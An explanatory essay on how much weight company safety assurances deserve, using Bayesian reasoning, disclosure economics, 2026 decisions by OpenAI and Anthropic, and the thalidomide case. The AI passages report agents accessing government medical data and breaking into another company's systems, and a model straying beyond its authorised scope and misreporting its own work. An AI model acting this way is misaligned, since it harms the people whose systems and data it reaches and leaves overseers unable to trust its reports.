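# Company assurances of safety and the evidence behind them

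## What it means to say that a product is safe

Companies that sell medicines, aircraft, cars, cigarettes and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have at times assured the public that their products are safe. Such an assurance may appear on a box, in a press release or in testimony to legislators, and it can lead a parent to buy the product or a legislator to decide that a new law can wait. How much they should rely on it depends on exactly what the company has asserted and how strongly the evidence supports it. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have studied both questions for decades, mostly for older products. AI developers are now the main case because they give such assurances about systems that few outsiders can fully examine.

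A hypothetical company makes a small electric heater for homes and prints "safe" on the box.

### Risk that society tolerates

A standard definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft technical standards. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a heater that often scorches the carpet and one that very rarely burns down a house both pose a risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

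A safe product can still hurt someone under this definition. ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protection from all hazards, and they advise drafters to drop the adjective wherever it adds no information. For example, they prefer "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering" because the longer phrase describes what the floor is supposed to do.

Under this definition, the seller also does not set the threshold. The company can measure how often its heater starts fires, but the society exposed to those fires judges whether the rate is tolerable. The tolerable level differs between settings, since a factory can train its workers and issue protective equipment while a household mostly cannot. It also changes over time, and ISO/IEC ask drafters to review it when new technology makes further improvement affordable. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on energy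 storage systems in an online technical vocabulary, similarly notes that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

In this sense, a product is safe or unsafe for a particular use. ISO/IEC count both the intended use, which the manual describes, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that anyone familiar with human behaviour could predict. This includes the behaviour of children and elderly people. If a heater's manual forbids covering it but many households dry socks on it anyway, the resulting fires count against the heater's safety. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese safety terminology, points to standards for risks that arise from a design's limitations or from foreseeable misuse while the system works without any fault. A heater can work exactly as designed and still set a curtain alight, so its safety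 does not depend on what its designers hoped or believed.

Writers on AI have not agreed on a definition of safety. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at a workshop of the US National Science Foundation used the word for a system's staying within permitted states, its resistance to hostile inputs, and people's perception of it. A system can meet either of the technical definitions and still strike its users as unsafe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, but does not specify how unlikely or in what use. An earlier edition centred its definition on harmful outputs. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that a model is only one component, and that unsafe behaviour also arises from the people, procedures and training around it. *Safety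 Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that no standard method exists for assessing "general" safety, because the assessment is intractable without a context. The risk from a heater also depends on context, since it differs between the tiled floor of a workshop and the bedside of someone who cannot get up.

The idea of tolerable risk is itself disputed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, holds that a safety claim covers all the conditions the analysts foresaw and that its aim is to eliminate losses, whereas risk management only keeps their probability below some limit. The paper accepts that evidence can falsify such a claim but never establish it absolutely. This standard is a good target for designers, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to allow a mass-market product, since a single fire in ten years would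 refute the claim for the best heater and the worst alike. If the claim is instead about failure rates, evidence can count in the product's favour and a buyer can compare two products. The stricter standard is more persuasive where one failure would be a catastrophe, because nobody can then learn the rate by counting failures.

### Four statements behind one word

When a company's spokesman says "our heater is safe", he may mean any of four things, and the listener may take him to mean another of the four.

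| Statement | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| "We intend it to be safe" | The people in charge want to keep the risk tolerable | They know of an intolerable danger and accept it, or do not care |
| "We follow a safety process" | Staff carry out the reviews and tests that the process prescribes | Staff skip them, or the process exists only on paper |
| "We believe it is safe" | The people who say so hold that belief | They privately doubt it |
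| "It causes harm H less often than R in use U" | In use U, the rate of H is below R | The rate of H is R or higher |

Each statement needs a different kind of check. Budgets and internal messages provide evidence about intentions and beliefs. An auditor can examine a process, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) offers a structured model for assessing safety-related processes. Checking the last statement requires finding out how often the harm happens. Drug regulation uses a similar form of statement. In *E-Synthesis*, a framework for combining evidence about side effects, the hypothesis is that drug D causes harm E in population U. The heater statement adds a rate, because hardly anyone doubts that a heater can start a fire.

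A company can mean well, follow its safety process and believe its product is safe, yet still make a false statement about harm. Suppose the heater's engineers wanted to protect their customers, completed every review in the company handbook, and ran forty heaters for a month in a bare test room without trouble. They believe the heater starts fewer than one fire a year for every 100,000 in use. But people at home drape towels over it, which no step in the handbook covers, and the actual rate is four. Conversely, a cynical firm that skips its reviews may, by luck or by copying a good design, sell a heater that rarely starts a fire.

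This is why a listener who presses a spokesman on his sincerity may get a truthful answer and still learn little about fires.

### Turning the slogan into a safety claim

A safety claim is an assurance specific enough to check. The word "safe" on a heater's box would need several more details to count as one.

It needs a harm, to begin with. Take fires that spread beyond the heater; burns and electric shocks would need claims of their own, so "safe" without qualification stands for a whole bundle of claims. It needs users, and if the company leaves out children and people with limited mobility it leaves out those whom a fire is most likely to kill. It needs conditions. "When used as directed" would exclude the towels, so the claim has to mention them, along with overnight running and extension leads. Then comes a rate, with a unit that allows counting, and a period, since a safety switch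 that works in the first winter may stick in the eighth. Last comes a comparison, because few buyers can tell whether one fire in 100,000 is good or bad until they know what the alternatives do. The result runs like this:

> In private homes, the heater starts at most one fire that spreads per 100,000 heaters per year during its first ten years, and no more such fires than oil-filled radiators of equal output start in similar homes. Both limits cover homes with children and with people of limited mobility, as well as use overnight, on an extension lead or under laundry.

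ISO/IEC recommend that people who write standards state requirements a tester can verify, rather than only describe the design. For a mobile machine's brakes, for example, the requirement should give a stopping distance in metres from a speed of 20 km/h.

A specific claim can be false, or it can be true and still damning. "At most one fire per hundred heaters per year" can be checked, but no regulator should accept that rate. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish estimating a risk from judging whether it exceeds the tolerable level. Evidence about fires can settle the estimate, but the judgement also requires deciding how many fires to tolerate.

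### How evidence moves belief

Evidence for the heater claim will rarely be conclusive, so it helps to have a measure of its strength. The usual one is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the effect on belief. In its odds form it reads:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

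Suppose a cautious buyer gives the heater claim a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1:3. A laboratory then runs a batch of heaters under towels for many nights. If the claim is true, the batch has a 95% chance of getting through without a fire; the other 5% covers bad luck and mistakes in the set-up. If the claim is false, the chance is only 10%. The batch gets through, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 9.5:3 and the buyer's confidence from 25% to 76%.

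The same arithmetic applies to the other things a company may mean by "safe". Suppose nine in ten makers of heaters that meet the claim follow a safety process, and so do six in ten makers of heaters that fail it. Learning that this company follows one then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the buyer's probability that the heater meets the claim from 25% to 33%. If makers print "safe" on the box equally often for heaters that meet the claim and heaters that fail it, the ratio is 1, and reading the word leaves the buyer's probability unchanged.

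These figures are invented, and people will argue about the figures for real products. The measure is still useful because calculating it requires considering how likely we would be to see this evidence if the claim were false, which listeners tend to skip. It also separates disagreement about the starting odds from disagreement about the strength of the evidence. A buyer who started at 25% and one who started at 60% will reach different probabilities after the towel trial, but they can agree that the trial multiplied the odds by 9.5. A second trial multiplies the odds by another 9.5 only if its errors are independent of those in the first, and two trials in the same laboratory with the same badly chosen kind of towel are not independent.

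### When "no evidence of harm" is evidence

Companies often argue that a product is safe because nobody has found that it does any harm. Logic textbooks list this as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, replied that some versions of it are legitimate reasoning and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use the example of arguing that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The strength of that argument depends largely on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it would have revealed the harm if it existed.

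The towel trial had a sensitivity of 90%. Suppose the laboratory instead ran the heaters for ten minutes in an empty room, and that this trial would expose a bad heater only one time in ten. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and would raise the buyer's probability that the heater is safe from 25% to 26%. The company could say after either trial that "testing found no evidence of fire risk".

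Finding harm is usually stronger evidence than finding none. Hahn and colleagues show that, for someone who starts from even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when a test is reasonably informative and raises false alarms less often than it misses real harms. The towel trial is such a test. If a heater had caught fire, the buyer's confidence in the claim would have dropped from 25% to about 2%.

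Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, states the conditions more generally. The absence of bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, provided that somebody looked and that tracks are more likely to appear if a bear came than if none did. If nobody looked, the lack of observed tracks is not evidence either way, and Stephens applies this to drugs whose side effects nobody has investigated. Background knowledge can also undo the inference. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the absence of tracks is no longer evidence that no bear came. The heater company would be hiding evidence in the same way if it paid fire victims to keep quiet.

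Eva and Hartmann discuss the argument that one may leave a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They point out that standard Bayesian theory has no agreed way to update on the mere absence of relevant evidence. Stephens avoids this difficulty by treating the failed search for evidence as the observation. This approach works for the towel trial but gives no support to a company that has not searched, which seems right.

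ISO/IEC warn that the absence of an incident history "does not necessarily imply a low risk". How strongly a lack of reported incidents suggests that a product is safe depends on how complete the record is. Railway timetables list every stop, so if a station is missing from one, the train almost certainly does not stop there. A file of customer complaints is much less complete, because a family whose house has burned down may never learn that the heater was the cause. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students judged inferences from timetables, library catalogues, hospital notes and newspaper archives. The weight they gave to the absence of a report, relative to a positive report, varied with the source.

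Null results in medical research vary in how well they support the absence of an effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) assessed that support for 43 findings of "no effect" from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The support was strong on average but varied considerably, and study size predicted it better than the usual significance statistic did. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* found much weaker support. Only about a fifth of the non-significant findings supported "no effect", and nearly two thirds came from data too insensitive to decide either way. Both analyses looked mainly at whether treatments work, so the proportions may differ in safety studies. But safety studies can also fail to find an effect without showing that there is none,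 and the problem may be worse there because serious harms are often rarer than the benefits a trial sets out to measure.

### Who has to show it

Sometimes somebody must decide without useful evidence on either side. The burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence, and who prevails if nobody does. If no one has tested the heater, the company can still sell it under a rule that allows heaters on the market until someone shows they are dangerous, but not under a rule that requires the maker to demonstrate a tolerable fire rate before the first sale. The buyer's confidence is 25% in both cases. Similarly, a court that acquits for lack of proof has not found that the defendant is innocent.

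A company that answers criticism with "nobody has shown our product to be dangerous" may be right about the burden of proof while offering no evidence about the product. In ordinary argument, the burden usually falls on whoever makes the claim, and the company claimed the product was safe when it printed that on the box. The company also holds the test logs and complaint letters. If the law puts the burden on people who cannot see those files, the company has little reason to search them and benefits from not knowing what they contain. How strong the evidence must be is a separate choice. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes attempts to frame that choice for criminal trials in terms of probability.

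A committee that hears "our product is safe" may have little more than the speaker's word, or it may also have trial results, accident counts and the findings of outside examiners. It can judge each of these, including the speaker's word, by how much it should shift a reasonable person's belief that the product causes harm H less often than R in use U.

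## Theory: what a seller's word is worth as evidence

A company's assurance that its product is safe is evidence only to the extent that companies with unsafe products are less likely to give one. Suppose 80% of the products in a market are safe, and companies give this assurance for all of the safe products and 95% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 800 safe ones and 190 unsafe ones will come with the assurance, so hearing it should raise a buyer's confidence that a product is safe from 80% to only about 81%. If the product instead passed a test that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass, the buyer's confidence should rise to about 97%.

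| What the buyer learns | Safe products, of 800 | Unsafe products, of 200 | Chance that the product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker says "safe" | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| The maker does not say it | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| The product passes the test | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| The product fails the test | 40 | 180 | 18% |

Nearly all of the buyer's 81% confidence comes from how common safe products are in that market. If the product is of a new kind and he gives it only a 30% chance of being safe, the maker's assurance raises that to 31%.

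If only 10% of the makers of unsafe products said "safe", hearing the word would raise the buyer's confidence that the product is safe from 80% to 98%, slightly more than the test does. So it matters what could stop the maker of an unsafe product from calling it safe.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and the hearer cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel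 (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

For example, suppose a heater's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the maker knows it. The buyer wants his reliance on the heater to equal that number, but the maker wants it to be 0.1 higher. The maker therefore cannot credibly report the exact number, because if buyers believed such reports, the maker of a heater whose safety is 0.5 would report 0.6.

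Two rough words can still be credible. Makers below 0.3 say "poor" and makers above 0.3 say "good". A buyer who hears "poor" relies on the heater at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "good" relies on it at 0.65. A maker at exactly 0.3 wants the buyer to rely on it at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two words. Everyone below him prefers "poor" and everyone above him prefers "good", so nobody gains by lying. In general, if the maker wants extra reliance *b*, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary is zero, so every maker says "good" and the buyer learns nothing from it.

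Many sellers have even less credibility. A firm that earns money on each heater it sells wants buyers to think as well of the heater as possible, whether or not it is safe, so in this model its claim that the heater is safe gives buyers no information.

Speakers usually face some penalty for false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this case, which lies between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and the theory of disclosure, where speakers can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Its main result is that speakers exaggerate. However heavy the penalty for lying, some makers of middling products still make the same top claim as the makers of the best ones. The penalty is heavier for a false statement in a share prospectus or sworn testimony than for one in an advertisement, so hearers can give more weight to what a company says there. But "safe" is close to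 the strongest claim a company can make, and claims at that level are the ones that makers of middling products share with makers of the best.

### When silence ought to count as bad news

A company may also hold test logs, failure counts or a laboratory certificate. If it can withhold such evidence but not forge it, theory predicts that it will reveal everything, even if no law requires it to. Grossman argued this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

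Suppose heaters come in five grades, from 1 (many fires) to 5 (hardly any), with equal numbers in each grade, and every maker has a certificate showing its heater's grade. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average grade, 3. The makers of 4s and 5s can do better than that, so they publish.
2. The silent makers now have 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2. The makers of 3s publish.
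3. Only 1s and 2s remain silent, with an average of 1.5, and the makers of 2s publish.
4. Buyers now know that a silent maker has a 1.

The argument holds only if every maker has a certificate and every buyer knows it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers the case where investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has nothing to disclose or is hiding something. Suppose only half the heater makers have ever tested their product. The untested heaters average 3, and makers with bad certificates can keep quiet and pass as untested. The process now stops early. Tested makers of 3s, 4s and 5s publish, tested makers of 1s and 2s keep quiet, and buyers value a silent maker's heater at about 2.6, which is more than a known 1 or 2 would fetch. Fewer than a third of the silent makers are hiding a certificate, so a buyer who assumed that any given one was would usually be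 wrong.

A maker in this market does best to test in private and publish only a good result. He also gains if buyers are unsure whether he has tested. If nine makers in ten had tested, and buyers knew it, a silent maker's heater would be worth only 1.7, so makers of heaters worth 2 would publish.

AI incidents raise the same difficulty, since outsiders cannot hold a company's silence against it if they do not know there is anything to report. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials after agents it had built accessed Australian government medical data.

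Hearers also have to draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, and often they do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not misreport it. The second player earned more the closer his guess came to the number, and the first earned more the higher the guess. The first players showed high numbers and withheld low ones. The second players guessed too high when they saw nothing, unless they had repeated feedback on how they were doing. They knew that every first player had a number, so the doubt Dye described cannot explain the high guesses.

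A company that stays quiet about a bad result can expect many people to give it too much credit. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found a similar pattern in shops. Before the United States required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them but most of the fattiest did not. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest lost sales.

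### Warranties

A seller without a certificate can still support a claim of safety by promising to pay if the product does damage. Suppose a fire that spreads does £200,000 of damage, and two makers each consider promising to pay for any such fire in a heater's first ten years. If one in 100,000 of the first maker's heaters starts such a fire each year, the promise costs him an average of £20 per heater. If four in 100,000 of the second maker's do, it costs him £80. When buyers will pay £50 more for a heater with the promise, only the first maker gains by offering it. In Grossman's account, a seller who offers less than full cover reveals that his product is worse.

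The promise is informative because it costs the maker of a dangerous heater more than the maker of a safe one. Spence made this point about education and employers in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An expensive act, such as a lavish advertisement about safety, doesn't help the public distinguish careful companies from careless ones if it would cost both the same.

A heater maker's warranty against fire compensates victims only if he is solvent when they claim and they can show that his heater caused the fire. He also bases its terms on the fire rate he expects. If his engineers never considered towels left on the heater, he will readily offer the warranty and lose money on it.

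### Why sincerity is not enough

Much public argument about companies concerns whether their leaders mean what they say. Suppose a maker has a 0.9 chance of sincerely intending a safe product, a 0.8 chance of then finding the serious hazards, and a 0.8 chance of fixing what he finds. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Conclusive proof of his sincerity would raise it to 0.64. If the chance that he is sincere stayed at 0.9, but better tests raised the chance of finding the hazards from 0.8 to 0.9, the overall chance would rise to 0.65.

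The figures already allow for a sincere maker looking harder for hazards, since 0.8 is the chance that a maker who cares will find them. But they leave out luck. If an insincere maker has a 30% chance of ending up with a safe product, proof of sincerity adds even less, raising the chance that the product is safe from 0.61 to 0.64. The figures also treat all the hazards as one. If a product has five separate hazards and a sincere maker has a 0.64 chance of finding and fixing each, the maker will remove all five only about one time in nine.

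Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objected that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice if that belief were false. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because he has promised to act on Anthropic's belief, which will be wrong if the company has missed the hazard.

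### Whom a layperson should believe

Philosophers of testimony disagree about what entitles someone to believe what he is told. David Hume thought a hearer needs experience that reports of that kind usually prove true. Thomas Reid thought a hearer may believe a speaker unless he has a reason to doubt him. A seller stands to make money if the buyer believes him, which is a reason for doubt, so on either view the buyer of a heater should want more than the maker's word that it is safe.

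*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree when he cannot follow their reasoning. It lists five things to go on: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what credentials others have given each expert, what interests or biases each may have, and how often each has been right. Agreement adds little if the others only repeat the first expert's view. Three employees who all call a model safe because they read the same internal summary provide little more evidence than one would.

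Past accuracy is the most useful of the five for safety, because a layperson can often check it. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. People can later check a specific safety claim in the same way, but a company that only ever says "safe" builds no record that anyone could check.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002) that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest, and that they need usable evidence to do so. She rejected the common complaint that the public trusts too little, and thought more trust a bad aim if some of it goes to people who do not deserve it. In later work she described trustworthiness as honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Honesty corresponds roughly to the 0.9 in the calculation above, and competence to the two figures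 of 0.8. A company that asks for trust because its leaders are decent people is addressing its honesty but not its competence or reliability.

### The case for relying on the company

There is still a serious case for taking the company's word. It built the product, ran the tests and sees the complaints, so it usually knows of a fault before anyone else does. It can also lose a great deal if it is wrong. In the registration document, known as an S-1, that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its sale of shares, the company said people could sue over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies also sometimes accept losses to be cautious. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

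A company that knows more also has more to select from when it summarizes its records, so its knowledge is a better reason to ask for the records than to accept the summary. Liability deters a company only from harms that someone can trace to it, and only up to the amount it can pay. It is therefore a better deterrent for heater fires than for the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic also lists in the S-1.

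Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes passages in which Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. If so, a careless company suffers only part of the damage from its own failures, while the rest falls on companies that could not have prevented them, including careful ones. This weakens the reputational incentive that the public is supposed to rely on.

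The remaining kind of evidence is caution that requires a company to give something up. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not. Two decisions from the autumn of 2026 show how much such acts can establish.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

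Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later told a committee of British MPs that the decision was "evidence that OpenAI takes safety really seriously", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He was right that it is evidence, and the decision had a downside for OpenAI. Jackson gives the company credit for it, noting that it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also doubts that it was a stunt to excite investors, because talk of safety problems had lately been making them nervous.

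The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a less serious company would have been to shelve the model too. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its own work, so ordinary quality control could have led to the same decision. Another incident would also have been expensive after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. If a serious company would shelve such a model 60% of the time and a less serious one 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who was already 90% sure that OpenAI was serious would become 96% sure. With the earlier figures for finding and fixing hazards, his estimate that a given OpenAI product is safe would rise from 0.58 to 0.62. The estimate of a sceptic who began at 50% would rise more, but only from 0.32 to 0.48.

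OpenAI's decision to hold back a model also affects the evidence for the models it released. If it had never held one back, outsiders could reasonably suspect that its release tests never block a model, in which case passing them would be no evidence of safety. Outsiders now know that at least one model failed, but the value of a pass depends on how many unsafe models would pass, which they do not know.

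OpenAI released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September after the same kind of internal review. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. However, the institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have been aware of the simulation. Shelving its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, does not explain or resolve that result. OpenAI also intends to build future versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jackson points out that the public has only the company's word that it will correct the faults first.

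### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the second of his essays that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The two main reasons he gave were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to improve its alignment (how well its conduct matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

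A delay is hard to observe from outside. The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by delaying, and a company indifferent to safety could have announced the same delay just as easily.

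The S-1 is better evidence of a delay than the essay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The newsletter Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the reason given in October was narrower. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports it as protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Any owner would want to guard such valuable assets, so that part of the delay is weak evidence of concern for the public. Work on alignment would be stronger evidence, but the source for that is mainly Amodei's essay.

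It is also uncertain how much Anthropic lost by pausing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the company warned in its S-1 that such pauses could delay revenue. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused, but investors showed no sign of alarm. Anthropic's existing models stayed on the market, and it had released two more, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

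Some of what Anthropic announced with the delay would be harder to fake. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. If that were untrue, a hundred people would know it, and another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected that someone would blow the whistle on a sham pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders can partly check that, because they can see whether a new model is on sale, though not whether it would otherwise have been ready. Checking the training dates would take someone inside the company who does not answer to it, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to give access to.

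Taken at face value, the delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some time to meet a standard it has set for itself, but it concerns a model that does not yet exist. Amodei wrote that the new standard was higher than the one the company met when it made the decision, so Anthropic trained the Claude models now in use under a less strict standard. They may still be safe enough, since a more capable model may need stricter handling. At the hearing where Duff Gordon cited Astra, Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said of the company's deployed models, "we think they are safe". This states a belief, and a six-week delay to a later model does not show how often the present ones cause harm.

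## Case histories: assurances later checked against company files

Outsiders can usually find out what a company tested, and what its staff believed, only after a regulator, court or legislature obtains its records. This happened with the sedative thalidomide, cigarettes and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The makers of thalidomide had never run the relevant test, the cigarette companies had evidence against their own statement, and Boeing relied on an assumption about pilots that its own test contradicted.

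### Thalidomide: the missing test

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German drug company, began selling thalidomide in 1957 under the name Contergan. It advertised the drug as "excellent for babies", according to Time's *Medicine*. The British distributor, Distillers Company (Biochemicals), ran a 1958 advertisement headed "Safe sedation". *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* recounts that sellers elsewhere described the drug as "free from untoward side effects" and deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it.

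Grünenthal could truthfully have said that it had tested thalidomide on animals for three years. But *The History of Thalidomide* calls the preclinical tests superficial and says nobody gave the drug to a pregnant animal before patients took it. Wellcome Collection notes that the few human trials did not include pregnant women either, although the makers sold the drug for morning sickness. Thalidomide can severely damage a fetus in the first three months of pregnancy. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that the drug injured some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and that many more died in the womb.

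In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide. Merrell maintained the drug was absolutely safe, even for children, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner.

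At the time, a company could market a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it, and that she had no data to do so. Kelsey's own account says that a reviewer could also stop the sixty-day period by declaring an application incomplete, as long as she specified what it lacked. The company then had to supply the missing material and resubmit. Kelsey could therefore ask for evidence of safety without having evidence of harm.

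The first application had several problems. The chemist Lee Geismar, who read German, found mistakes in the translated papers. The pharmacologist Jiro Oyama questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Poor absorption may have been the only reason animals survived large doses. Merrell had also sent about thirty doctors' reports, but Kelsey found most of them "more testimonials than scientific studies" and asked for better ones.

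Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for the company, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. He went to Europe and reported that the effect was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey asked for documentation and asked Merrell to question the American doctors who had given patients the drug for a long period. She believed these enquiries turned up several cases.

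Nerve damage in adults who took thalidomide led Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell had one relevant study, of women who took the drug late in pregnancy to sleep more comfortably. The company was unwilling to run another and offered to print a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its investigators, some of whom thought the FDA was being obstructive, to a conference with the agency. Their criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because they realized that nobody had the data.

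Kelsey also asked for case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy. Murray replied that so many people had used it that any problem would already have come to light. But doctors could easily miss the harm. A. L. Speirs, a doctor in Scotland, asked ten mothers of malformed babies what drugs they had taken, and both the mothers and their doctors gave vague or negative answers. He then had the prescription records searched and found that at least eight of the ten had taken thalidomide, Time reported.

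H. Weicker, who was looking for the cause of the deformities in Germany, asked medical centres in the United States whether they had seen more of them. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker discounted those cases because he believed that Americans could already buy thalidomide, and that if the drug were to blame, babies would have been born with deformities all over the country. Kelsey says that a letter from the German firm gave him the false impression that the drug was on sale there.

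Merrell told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide, and it withdrew its own application the following March. Warsh (2018) writes that during the FDA's review, Merrell had five tons of the drug in American warehouses ready to sell. It had also given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, although the list it sent Kelsey contained only thirty or forty names. Kelsey thought the FDA's letter had given Merrell an excuse for the short list, because it asked only about doctors whose patients had taken the drug for several months. The FDA eventually linked about ten deformed births to the thalidomide Merrell had handed out. An FDA memo of October 1962 called the distribution to doctors a "physician's sample promotion scheme", according to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a survivors' account.

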